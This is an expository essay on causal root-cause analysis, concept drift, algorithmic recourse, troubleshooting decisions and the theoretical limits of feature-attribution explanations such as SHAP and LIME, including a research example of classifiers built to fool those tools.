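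The method requires the causal graph and the equations, which must hold even in conditions that almost never occur. Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024) object to this last requirement in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*. An equation fitted to ordinary days may be badly wrong about how a web server behaves when the database is ten times slower than usual, which is when an explanation is needed. Newer methods require less. The method in Schkoda and Janzing's *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2026) can shortlist causes without a graph if the disturbance is strong and spreads through the same linear equations as in normal operation.

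Causes can also act after a delay. Schwarz, Oberpriller and Klaassen (2026), in *Causal explanations of outliers in systems with lagged time-dependencies*, extended the method to causes at earlier moments and tested it on a simulated factory, where a battery keeps the power drawn from the grid below a limit. They introduced seven kinds of disturbance, such as a heat surge, a dead battery or three jobs arriving within three minutes. They checked whether the method ranked the disturbed quantity among the three most likely causes of each resulting peak in power use. The better of their two versions succeeded for 61% of peaks with the shortest look-back and 82% with a look-back of 10 minutes. A simple rule that compared increases just before the peak succeeded for 14%.

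The dead battery is hard to handle in any search for a single root cause, because neither the battery nor the machines' demand explains a peak alone. The battery uses no power itself, and a peak occurs only when the machines also happen to draw a lot. Schwarz and colleagues gave the model the actual program of the battery's controller, which has no noise term, so the method can never attribute a peak to the controller. If an engineer had set the controller's threshold badly, the method would have attributed the peak to something else.

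### When the pattern itself changes

Sometimes the operator needs to explain a change across many cases. A fraud team might find that flags have doubled since March, or a maintenance team might find that a plant's pumps trip more often than they did last year. Machine learning researchers use the term "concept drift" for a change in the pattern of the data over time. Drift can make a classifier unreliable, but it can also be the first sign that something in the world has changed.

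*Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (Komnick, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) adds time to the causal graph as a variable. Nothing in the data causes time to pass, so no arrows point to it. If the pattern in the data has changed, at least one arrow must lead from time to another variable. The variables these arrows point to changed directly, and any changes further along the graph are only consequences of those.

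Their example is a street that is dry in the evening because a timer has switched off the sprinkler, which also switches off when it rains. Time affects the sprinkler, which affects the street. To restore the daytime pattern, someone would have to run the sprinkler except when it rains. If they left it running all the time, the street would be wet, but the sprinkler would no longer respond to the weather, which would be a new change from the daytime pattern.

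For the pumps, this would distinguish two explanations of more frequent low readings. If strainers are clogging more often, the arrow from time leads to the strainer. If the transmitters are wearing out, the arrow leads to the reading, because the same pressure now produces a different number. A plant would again need separate pressure measurements to tell the two apart.

Komnick and colleagues tested the idea on data sampled from models of two public datasets, one on adults' jobs and incomes and one on Portuguese students. They built in sudden changes, such as more women working in science and technology jobs, and used a standard program to work out the graph from the data. The program recovered the graphs badly, getting only 19 of 38 arrows right for the adults and 8 of 26 for the students before any change. Yet it linked time to occupation in 9 of 10 runs of the jobs scenario. In a scenario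 where girls received extra school support, it identified that support as what had changed in all 10 runs.

So locating a change may be much easier than recovering the whole graph, at least when the change is abrupt and large, as these were. But locating a change doesn't identify its cause. An analyst who learns that the mix of payment devices changed in March still has to find out whether customers bought new phones, criminals changed their methods, or the bank updated the software that identifies devices.

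### Layered systems, built and proposed

AURORA is a working system that combines the layers. De Silva, Lapkovskis and colleagues (2026) designed it for small computers that process data near cameras and sensors (*An Uncertainty-Aware Resilience Micro-Agent for Causal Observability in the Computing Continuum*). Partial failures in these computers have overlapping symptoms. For example, a congested network, an overloaded processor and a memory leak can all slow the service down.

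AURORA uses a Bayesian network to estimate how likely each cause is, given the current measurements. The most likely cause can still be wrong, because several measurements get worse together. So for each candidate, the program also compares the predicted chance of a service failure under two interventions in the model, one that sets the candidate to its observed value and one that sets it to a harmless value. The difference measures the candidate's causal effect. The final ranking combines this effect with the severity of the reading and bonuses for certain positions in the graph, so it partly reflects the designers' beliefs about where faults usually begin.

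The program acts only if it is confident enough of the cause and if the model's predictions for the repair pass a second check. Otherwise it passes the case to a larger computer. In the team's experiments, the program took no destructive actions, and its repair accuracy was 62.0%. Both results matter, because a system that never acted would also do no damage. The team drew the causal graph by hand. They had tried letting the program learn it, but switched this off because errors in a learned graph could mislead the diagnosis without anyone noticing.

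Much of the evidence about people comes as text, unlike the numerical data from pumps and servers. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes the Glassbox framework for decisions that rely on such text. A language model reads the case file, and a Bayesian network then does the reasoning that leads to the decision. Leonelli accepts Rudin's criticism of explanations added afterwards, but thinks Rudin's remedy of using interpretable models instead has become impractical where organizations depend on language models, since a decision tree can't read a case file.

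The framework has three layers, which divide responsibility more than computation. In the governance layer, legal and subject experts decide which variables the network contains and how they are connected. In the inference layer, the language model proposes a value for each variable, and the network checks whether the values fit together and computes the result. The accountability layer keeps the full record for audits and appeals.

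Leonelli illustrates this with an invented application for a benefit. The language model is confident that the applicant is unemployed but finds weak signs of a regular income. The network flags the combination as unlikely, and the system asks the language model to look again at the evidence about income only. The second reading finds no income, and the record then contains these probabilities:

| Condition | Probability |
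|---|---|
| Unemployed | 0.91 |
| No income received | 0.83 |
| Resident | 0.97 |
| Sufficient contributions | 0.88 |
| Eligible | 0.87 |

An applicant or a reader can challenge any line of this. If the law requires all four conditions, the probability that they all hold can't be higher than the lowest of their individual probabilities, 0.83. A result of 0.87 means that the network counts some people as qualifying without meeting every condition. The law may allow this, or someone may have filled in the network wrongly. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how people can use an explicit model to find a questionable assumption that they couldn't see from the score alone.

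Leonelli proposes entering the language model's readings into the network as virtual evidence, which shifts a probability without fixing it. Suppose 20% of similar applicants have an income, and the language model's reading is nine times as likely for someone with an income as for someone without. The odds that the applicant has an income rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. Entering the reading as a fact would raise the probability to 100%. The ratio of nine is hard to obtain because a language model's confidence in its next word is not a likelihood of this kind, and Leonelli concedes that nobody has a principled way to convert one into the other.

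The second reading is also a weak point, because the system asks again when the first answer is unusual. This puts pressure on cases that are unusual but true, such as an unemployed person with some regular income. Leonelli acknowledges that the framework has no formal rule yet for when the questioning should stop. If the experts specify the network wrongly, it will produce coherent records of wrong decisions, which people may trust more than a language model's unexplained answer.

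Glassbox is an unbuilt design. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an implemented system that also combines a language model with Bayesian inference, but its language model supplies the factors and helps set the probabilities. This saves the experts' time but gives up much of what Leonelli wants from the network, because, as the paper warns, the language model's biases and fabrications can pass into the network.

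The most ambitious proposal applies the idea of state to human behaviour. Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee (2026), in *You Are in Control of Your State*, begin with the fact that the same person reacts differently to the same event on different days. A student who gets the same comment on two essays may rewrite one and abandon the other. They attribute this to the person's state, which they define as a changing set of weights that determines how the person processes the next event. They set six requirements for a system that takes state into account:

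- estimate each person's current state, closer to hourly than daily;
- attribute an unexpected outcome to a biological, physiological, neuropsychological or contextual channel;
- time interventions to the moments when the state is changing;
- forecast what will happen to this individual under a given action;
- reconstruct what would have happened under a different action;
- keep the person's long-term welfare separate from measures of engagement such as clicks.

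The first two correspond to the state and cause layers, and the next two to the choice of action. The last is a useful addition that also applies outside psychology. A bank that judges its fraud system by how many alerts analysts close may get a system that produces easy-to-close alerts.

The paper offers very little evidence. It is a position paper without quantitative findings, and many of its charts are illustrations rather than plots of measured data. It draws on a behavioural platform in India with more than 200,000 users, about 70% of them students. Two of its three authors co-founded the company that runs the platform and hold shares in it, and patent applications cover the methods. The platform records what users do and what they report about themselves, but not their heart rate, hormones or sleep patterns, so it could hardly tell a biological cause from a neuropsychological one,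 which is necessary to meet the second requirement.

Another problem is that state, as defined here, can't be observed directly. Nobody can inspect a set of weights in a student's mind the way an engineer can open the pump and look at the bearing. If the student reacts differently on Tuesday, one can always conclude that her state was different. Biswas and colleagues do propose tests, such as finding two occasions when a person was in a similar state but received different interventions, and predicting the second outcome from the first. This would test whether their estimates of state help predict outcomes, but it would not show what would have happened on the first occasion with the other intervention. It also requires a way to tell that two states are similar.

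## From causes to actions: choosing an intervention

Knowing the cause of a problem isn't enough to decide what to do about it. Heavy rain may cause a flood, but nobody can stop the rain. An action also has to be permitted, and a control-room operator may have no authority to take a pump apart. The action has to work in time, and its benefits have to outweigh its drawbacks. Choosing an action therefore requires a prediction of what each available one would change and a way to compare the results.

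### When one change causes another

A nearest counterfactual often can't be used directly as advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) explain why in *Algorithmic Recourse*, using a loan example that Beckers later adapted. An applicant has a salary of 75,000 and a bank balance of 25,000. The bank approves a loan if the salary plus five times the balance reaches 225,000, and this applicant's total is 200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000.

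Both treat salary and balance as unconnected. But suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that

balance = 0.3 × salary + money from other sources

Each extra unit of salary then adds 1 to the total directly and 1.5 through the balance, so a raise of only 10,000 closes the gap of 25,000. A salary of 85,000 brings the balance to 28,000 and the total to exactly 225,000.

To find such advice, Karimi and colleagues search for the cheapest action instead of the smallest change to the record:

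minimize cost(A; x) over feasible actions A, subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x), where x_A = F_A(F⁻¹(x)) and x_A is plausible

Here x is the applicant's record, h is the classifier, F stands for the equations of a structural causal model, and F_A for the same equations after action A. The new record x_A is a structural counterfactual, meaning the record that this applicant would have after acting. An action is feasible if the applicant can do it, and a record is plausible if a real person could have it. Computing x_A takes three steps:

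1. **Abduction:** work out the background values from the record. The applicant has 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500 from other sources.
2. **Action:** replace the equation for the variable that the applicant changes, here by setting salary to 85,000.
3. **Prediction:** recompute everything else. The balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The first step fits the advice to the individual. For example, someone with the same salary but no money from other sources would need a salary of 90,000.

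Karimi and colleagues prove that ordinary counterfactual advice is guaranteed to work, in general, only if the variables a person changes do not influence any other inputs. The balance meets this condition, so adding 5,000 to it works. Salary does not meet it, and a raise to 100,000 would take the total to 262,500. The advice still succeeds, but the raise is 15,000 larger than necessary. In other cases the advice may fail. For example, moving a rice field uphill to improve the predicted yield also makes the field colder, by about 1 °C per 100 metres, so the prediction may not change at all.

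The team also tried the method on German credit records, with equations fitted by linear regression. For one 32-year-old man whom the classifier rated a risk, the ordinary advice was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 rejected applicants, the ordinary advice required changes that were 39% larger on average with one classifier and 65% larger with another, measuring each change as a share of that feature's range. No real applicant tried the advice, and the measure may not reflect how hard a change is to make. It treats getting a raise of 10,000 as about half as big a change as saving 5,000, but many employees would disagree that the raise is easier.

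The savings equation also does not specify how long saving takes. The raise adds 3,000 to the balance only after the applicant has had time to save it, so it does not help someone who needs the loan next month. If this applicant saved only 20% of the raise, the total would reach 220,000 and the bank would refuse again.

### What to leave alone

The safety deposit box in Beckers's version of the example predicts approval perfectly and even counts as an anchor, but renting one is useless as advice. Factors that do produce the outcome can be sufficient for it in three different senses, which Beckers separates:

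| Sufficiency | The outcome follows... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | if nobody interferes with anything else | Income of 50,000 and initial deposit of 25,000 |
| Direct | whatever anyone does to the other variables | Savings of 45,001 |
| Strong | if nobody interferes with certain named variables, whatever happens to the rest | Income of 50,000 and initial deposit of 25,000, if nobody interferes with savings |

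The applicant who spent 20,000 of the savings and lost the loan had received an explanation that was only weakly sufficient. Direct sufficiency rules out that mistake, but it is hard to satisfy, since even switching strainers would not work if the inlet valve were closed. Beckers therefore prefers strong sufficiency, which allows an explanation to rely on intermediate steps as long as it names them.

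Leaving a variable alone is different from holding it fixed. The raise to 85,000 works because it lets savings grow. An applicant who spent the extra money and kept the balance at exactly 25,000 would have a total of 210,000 and would not get the loan. Complete advice would be to raise the salary to 85,000, keep the 2,500 from other sources, and not interfere with how the savings build up. Beckers proves that the three kinds of sufficiency are the same if no input influences another, so the distinction matters only when inputs do influence each other, which is when ordinary counterfactual advice is unreliable.

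Even an action that is strongly sufficient for an outcome can be a bad way to achieve it. Suppose a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which put it out before the building burns down. As long as nobody interferes with the sprinklers, the fire is sufficient for the building to survive. But the absence of a fire would also have been sufficient, without relying on the sprinklers. Beckers's definition of an actual cause excludes the fire for this reason, so someone using it to choose an intervention would not start a fire to protect the building.

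### What a particular person can change

Karimi and colleagues sort variables into three groups: those that are immutable, such as race; those that can change only through other variables, such as a credit score; and those open to direct action, such as a bank balance. The pump's suction pressure belongs to the second group, because an operator can raise it only by acting on the strainer or a valve.

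Actions also differ in how they change a model's inputs. A greenhouse sets the temperature of a field regardless of altitude. Money borrowed from family adds to a bank balance while the usual saving continues, so the model should add the amount and keep the savings equation. One action can change several inputs at once. For example, a new job can raise someone's income and reset their length of employment.

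Feature attributions take none of this into account. Many US lenders send rejected applicants a list of the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) calls the result "reasons without recourse". For one applicant in the paper's credit data, each of the top four SHAP features either could not be changed, like age, or would not produce an approval if changed alone.

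Their alternative is the responsiveness score, the share of feasible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. For example, an invented 24-year-old applicant has three existing loans and no guarantor. The classifier would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so it scores 1, while age scores 0. The calculation only requires querying the classifier, but someone has to list the feasible changes first. It also counts all the changes equally, so 2/3 is not the applicant's real chance of approval.

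If every feature scores zero, either the applicant has to change several things at once or nothing will help. In another invented example, most applicants aged 60 or over failed to repay, whether or not they had savings of 60,000. The most accurate classifier therefore refuses them all, and advice to save more would waste their time. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation in such cases and notifying developers or regulators, but the applicant would surely want to be notified too.

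Feasibility also varies from person to person. A parent caring for a sick child may be unable to work longer hours, although the bank's model treats income as changeable. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking applicants what they can change before computing any advice. The features they say they cannot change become hard constraints. They rank or rate the others by how difficult they are to change, and these become soft constraints.

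In the experiments, hard constraints often made it much more difficult to find advice that would reverse the decision. Soft constraints interfered less, but the program still sometimes recommended changing the features that people least wanted to change. The constraints also revealed differences between social groups in how difficult the advice was to follow. The drop in success under hard constraints seems to me less a flaw in the method than a more accurate count, because advice that someone can't follow doesn't help them.

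### Improving the score or the real condition

Borrowing 5,000 from family would get the first applicant's loan approved, but the applicant would have another debt and be no better able to repay the bank. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the classifier's output, from improvement, a change in the condition the classifier is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid partly by their symptoms. Cough drops might get an infected visitor past the screening, but only something like vaccination lowers the risk of infection. Operators can also change the output without improving the condition. For example, a nurse who gives a drug for fever may lower a patient's risk score without treating the infection behind it.

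The causal method for the loan can recommend cough drops, because it models how the inputs affect each other but not how they relate to the real condition. Improvement-focused recourse has a different constraint:

- **Causal recourse:** P(classifier accepts | do(a), x) ≥ target
- **Improvement-focused recourse:** P(real condition is good | do(a), x) ≥ target

Both methods look for the least burdensome action a that meets the target. Only actions on causes of the condition can improve it, so the second method never recommends treating a symptom. Improvement also makes acceptance likely if the classifier correctly recognizes improvement on average. With an improvement probability of γ and a decision threshold of t, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). For γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance is at least 90%.

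König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated datasets. Wherever the classifier was easy to game, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse improved almost nobody's real condition. For a programming job, they recommended only polishing one's profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Improvement-focused recourse recommended a degree or work experience, which takes far more effort. But other classifiers trained on the same data usually rejected the applicants who had gamed the first one, and accepted nearly as many of those who had really improved as the first one did.

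These simulations gave the methods the correct causal model. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations. They aim instead for a high probability of success. If only the causal graph is available, they use the average effect of an action on similar people.

An applicant in a hurry may still prefer the quicker route, and it may work once, but it tends to stop working when many people take it. If rejected programmers all install a tool that posts code automatically, GitHub activity no longer indicates skill, and once the employer retrains the classifier, it will ignore that feature. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, call advice performatively valid if people who follow it and would satisfy the old classifier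 also satisfy the best retrained one. They show that advice can lose this property if it recommends changing effects of the real condition, or if the choice of action depends on those effects. In their experiments, improvement-focused recourse stayed valid in a wide range of settings, while the other two methods often did not.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, design the classifier and the advice together. Their program predicts how people will respond to a classifier, retrains it on the predicted responses, and repeats this until retraining no longer changes it. They tested it on simulated loan applicants and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. The more strongly people responded to advice, the more this method outperformed a classifier trained as if nobody would respond. With the constants estimated from these data,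 the proof that the method converges covers only response strengths up to about 0.00000001, while the experiments went up to 15. On the simulated applicants, full retraining did not converge at strengths of 5 and above.

### Weighing repairs, checks and waiting

An operator who knows what each action would do still has to choose under uncertainty. The pump's vibration and flow readings, for example, gave a 46% probability of a worn bearing, 38% of a blocked filter and 16% of no fault. Suppose an untreated bearing fault costs 100 and replacing the bearing costs 10, while an untreated filter fault costs 20 and cleaning the filter costs 1. A check that identifies the state for certain also costs 1.

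| Action | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.4555 × 100 + 0.3843 × 20 | 53.2 |
| Clean the filter only | 1 + 0.4555 × 100 | 46.6 |
| Replace the bearing only | 10 + 0.3843 × 20 | 17.7 |
| Do both repairs | 10 + 1 | 11.0 |
| Check first, then repair the fault | 1 + 0.4555 × 10 + 0.3843 × 1 | 5.9 |

Checking first is the best option as long as the check costs no more than about 6. Acting on the most likely cause alone costs three times as much. If the classifier score were still 0.84 but all of the risk came from the filter, the operator should clean the filter without checking first.

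The time the check takes can reverse the result, because doing both repairs at once would be cheaper if a worn bearing had more than about a 12% chance of failing during the check.

*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) describes a general method for choosing an intervention. The method dates from the 1990s, and Microsoft included a version for printing problems in a support kit for Windows 95. It compares the expected cost of starting with a repair, an observation or a temporary change of settings, takes the step with the lowest expected cost, updates its probabilities and compares again.

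If exactly one part is faulty and the operator can see after each repair whether the device works, the method's best order for repairs is by probability of the fault divided by cost of the repair, highest first. Suppose the operator knows that the pump has a fault, which makes the probabilities 54% for the bearing and 46% for the filter, and that a short delay does no harm. The ratios are 0.054 for the bearing and 0.46 for the filter, so the operator should clean the filter first even though the bearing is more likely to be faulty. The expected cost is 1 + 0.54 × 10 = 6.4, compared with 10.5 for starting with the bearing. It is also slightly cheaper than paying for the check, at 6.9, because cleaning the filter also tests whether it was the faulty part.

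In the printer example, fixing the fault would take 13.62 minutes on average when starting with repairs, and 13.71 when starting with the best simple observation. The best first step was to connect the printer directly and try to print, which brought the average down to 12.98 minutes, including 2 minutes to change the settings and restore them. If the page printed, the computer was probably fine and the fault was in the network. In simulations, allowing such changes cut the average repair time from 14.4 to 13.4 minutes, a small saving for one person that adds up over millions of printer faults.

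Acting on a device can make earlier observations out of date. Breese and Heckerman handle this with two linked copies of the model, one for before the action and one for after, and assume that the action leaves the mechanisms connecting causes to effects unchanged. The same reasoning applies to the toy model of the cooling-water pump, where the only possible faults are a clogged strainer and a faulty transmitter. If the pressure reading stays low after the operator switches to a clean strainer, the transmitter must be faulty.

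### Who may act

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interventions based on explanations are "ill-posed" unless someone models which actions are feasible and authorized. They mean that the problem has no definite answer until someone specifies what can be changed, by whom, and how the change affects the rest of the system. They are mainly concerned with changes to the model. For example, a developer can retrain a classifier, while a doctor who sees the same explanation may want to impose a safety rule but have no authority to retrain anything.

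In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 38% reported trouble fitting explanations into their workflows, but 44% said the methods had helped significantly. People evidently get some use out of explanations without a formal model of which actions each person may take. The survey team cautions that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found people enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

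The argument applies at least as well to actions in the world. Suppose the night operator is allowed to clean the pump's filter but not to replace the bearing, and cannot reach anyone who is allowed to replace it. Cleaning the filter immediately has an expected cost of 46.6, while checking first has an expected cost of 46.9. Checking was clearly the best first step before, but it is no longer worthwhile because it could only prevent an unnecessary cleaning. If the operator has the phone number of an engineer who is allowed to replace the bearing, checking first is best again, and the expected cost falls by about 40 minus the price of the call-out.

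## Can queries reveal how a classifier works?

People disagree first about how much a classifier's inputs and outputs can reveal. Those who explain classifiers from outside point out that every query is a real experiment. Critics reply that even a complete record of queries can fail to reveal the inner steps, as it did for the two networks that add the same three numbers in different orders.

Two fraud programs can work differently and still give the same outputs. Suppose one flags a payment if the device and the payee are both new. The other counts how many of the two are new and flags the payment if the count is two. They agree on all four combinations, so any explanation that depends only on the outputs, such as exact SHAP values, must be the same for both.

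An analyst handling today's flags doesn't need to know which program the bank is using, but the difference matters when somebody changes a step. If the vendor adds the country to the things the second program counts, a new device in a new country will raise a flag even when the payee is familiar. Nobody could have predicted this from the old queries, and the first program has no count to add a country to. A mechanism-level reason has to predict what changing a step would do, so queries alone can't supply one. The analyst can still query the updated program to find out how it behaves.

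A more practical problem is that nobody can try every input. A payment described by 40 yes-or-no features has about 1.1 trillion possible versions, and submitting them all at 1,000 queries a second would take 35 years. The bank therefore has to guess from the few payments it has tried how the classifier treats most others. Two classifiers can agree on every payment in the bank's records but differ on others, and their explanations can then differ too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that make the same predictions and finds that their feature attributions still differ.

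### When an explanation carries information

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person can validly conclude about other cases from an explanation of one. They first posted the paper in August 2025 and revised it in November 2026. Their framework starts with a set F of functions that the classifier could be, given what the person already knows. For example, F might contain all decision trees. The classifier f then gives a prediction for a case x₀, along with an explanation, and each narrows the set:

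- **Compatible with the prediction:** F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)
- **Also compatible with the explanation:** F_explain = all g in F_predict that could have received the same explanation at x₀

The explanation is informative if, for large enough random samples of other cases, there is some chance that functions in F_explain cannot produce every pattern of outputs that functions in F_predict can. This is a very weak requirement, since the explanation only has to rule out one pattern some of the time. An explanation that just repeats the prediction fails to meet it, even though it is perfectly accurate.

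The gradient, or slope of the output at one case, is the easiest explanation to analyse. If the score is a straight-line function of the amount, the score and gradient at one payment determine the score of every other payment. If the score can be any smooth curve, they determine none of the others. The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose any function g that gives the right prediction at x₀, and any finite list of other cases.
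2. None of those cases is exactly at x₀, so there is a small gap around x₀ that contains none of them.
3. Redraw g inside the gap so that it has the reported gradient at x₀, and leave it alone everywhere else.
4. The new function matches the prediction and the gradient, and still gives g's outputs on every case in the list.

Because g could have been anything, the gradient rules out nothing. Limiting how steep the function can be does not help. For example, let x be the change in an input from its current value, and let the score be 0.5 + 0.001 × sin(1000x). The gradient at x = 0 is 1, so a linear estimate puts the score at 0.6 when x = 0.1, but the score always stays between 0.499 and 0.501. The gradient is informative only if there is also a limit on how fast it can change.

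Günther and colleagues prove similar results for the other common methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the classifier could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or a polynomial of any degree | The gradient is limited and can change only at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth, or an additive model built from such trees | The classifier is a tree with a known maximum depth |
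| Anchor | A tree of any depth, when the rule holds in less than 100% of cases | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth or any continuous function, when a closer counterfactual might exist | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the counterfactual is certainly the nearest |

The result for additive models is surprising because SHAP works as well on them as on any model, recovering exactly how far each feature's contribution is from its average. But if the curve for age can jump anywhere, knowing that age 86 adds 0.35 to one patient's score doesn't limit what age 85 could add. A doctor can rule out such a jump by looking at the whole curve, which a readable model provides and a SHAP explanation of one patient does not.

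Anchors without exceptions and guaranteed nearest counterfactuals remain informative for complex classifiers because each describes the classifier's decisions throughout a region. If the nearest unflagged payment is 200 euros away, the classifier flags every payment closer than that. In practice, according to Günther and colleagues, programs search for counterfactuals by rules of thumb and can't guarantee finding the nearest one. Queries alone can't provide that guarantee for an arbitrary classifier with numerical inputs, because an exception could always lie between the points tested.

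Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem either. The negative results still hold for any finite number of explained cases (for anchors, as long as the rules do not overlap), because a sufficiently complex function can satisfy each explanation in its own small region. The common practice of averaging SHAP values over many cases therefore does not guarantee correct conclusions about how a classifier works in general. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some behaviour very unlikely without ruling it out.

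The theorems cover only tabular data. They also assume continuous numerical features, so they do not apply to the two toy programs, where anyone can test all four input combinations. The positive results are weaker than they may sound. Every real tree has a maximum depth, but in the proof this limit takes effect only once the sample has about as many cases as the tree has end points. That means 8 cases for a depth of 3 and about a billion for a depth of 30.

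### Attributions and guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines specific questions that people use attributions to answer, such as whether raising a feature would raise or lower the classifier's score, or whether the classifier responds at all to a feature such as a watermark on an x-ray. Its main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attribution scores add up to the gap between the classifier's output for this case and its average output. It is linear if, when a classifier adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution score depends only on that feature's function. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the case.

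Suppose a fraud classifier uses only the payment amount, its average score is 0.2, and a payment of 500 euros scores 0.5. Completeness requires the amount's attribution to be the difference, 0.3, whether the score rises or falls between 500 and 510 euros. So even with one feature, an analyst can't use the attribution to predict what a slightly larger payment would score.

The theorem generalizes this to any test based on the attribution:

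specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the test's chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is its chance of correctly reporting that the behaviour is absent. Each is calculated for the classifier that makes it lowest. Flipping a coin without looking at the attribution does as well as the test. The theorem requires a rich enough set of possible classifiers, and moderately large neural networks meet this requirement.

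A worst case may be rare, so the team also measured what happens with ordinary networks. They trained 10 networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They varied one feature at a time within 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions correctly indicated the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the image datasets.

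The success of gradients on tables is what Günther and colleagues' positive result would lead one to expect, though it may look inconsistent with their theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on simple tables are quite simple, so the gradient at a point is a fair guide to what happens nearby. But a user cannot know in advance whether a given classifier is like this.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated. It proposes scoring features in groups instead, which would suit the fraud program that reacts only when a new device and a new payee appear together.

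### When explanations disagree

Data scientists often get different answers when they run several explanation methods on the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that 21 of the 25 data scientists interviewed had often run into this. The paper also compares six methods on four datasets. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same positions. For images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while the pixel rankings from two gradient methods were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001.

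In a follow-up survey, the team showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that methods differ because they compute different quantities. Each quantity depends on choices such as what it means for a feature to be absent, what the case is compared with, and which altered copies count as similar. Asking which explanation is correct makes little sense until someone has specified the question. Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes attributions should report these choices. Their argument defends the methods well, but it doesn't help a nurse who sees one bar chart with no choices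 listed.

The defence also fails when repeated runs of one method give different explanations. This can happen with SHAP because the software usually fills in unknown features from a random sample of past records. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran it with samples of 100 records while keeping the classifier and the case the same. With a neural network trained on a large set of credit records, the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the usual leading feature stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs. The scores changed little, but small changes can reorder features with similar scores. Explanations of very confident predictions could also be unstable.

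Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of the records made the SHAP runs agree much better. But in 78% to 90% of comparisons on the credit data, the top three features then differed by more than the team's threshold from those computed with all the records. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) takes a similar precaution with SHAP and LIME, measuring how far attributions move when nothing has changed before counting any other movement as an effect.

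Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. The agreement then results from the training, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as independent confirmation of the explanations.

### Explanations that hide a bias

All of this assumes that the vendor is honest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers built to decide real cases by race or gender alone. The three datasets covered criminal defendants, crime rates in US communities, and German loan applicants. Explanations from LIME and SHAP still pointed to harmless features. The deception works because both tools query the classifier with artificial records that often look unlike real ones, and a classifier can treat the two differently.

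The experiment undermines explanations as evidence of fairness, but queries can still reveal bias. The classifiers discriminated on real records, so an auditor who compared their decisions by race or gender would have found the bias immediately. Subtler biases would be harder to find this way, because groups can also differ in ways that legitimately affect a decision.

Researchers have since extended the attack and tried to defend against it. Günther and colleagues' review covers work that manipulated counterfactual explanations, and a proof that auditing explanations after the fact is hard. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for LIME and SHAP. An organization with reason to distrust a vendor would still do better to test the classifier on its own records than to rely on explanations.

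### What the theorems leave open

Querying a classifier can answer specific questions about its decisions. To find out whether correcting one entry would clear a flag, an analyst can correct it and rerun the classifier. The theorems do not apply to this result, because they concern conclusions about untested inputs.

Questions about a whole range of inputs require more queries and some limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose the score can change by at most L per unit of a feature, and an analyst wants to know whether it changes by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries within that range will detect such a change with probability

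1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report a change if there is none. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For 10 features, their example takes roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. That is feasible for an auditor but perhaps not for an analyst who pays for each query. The same limit on the score does not rescue SHAP, which can still do no better than guessing in the worst case.

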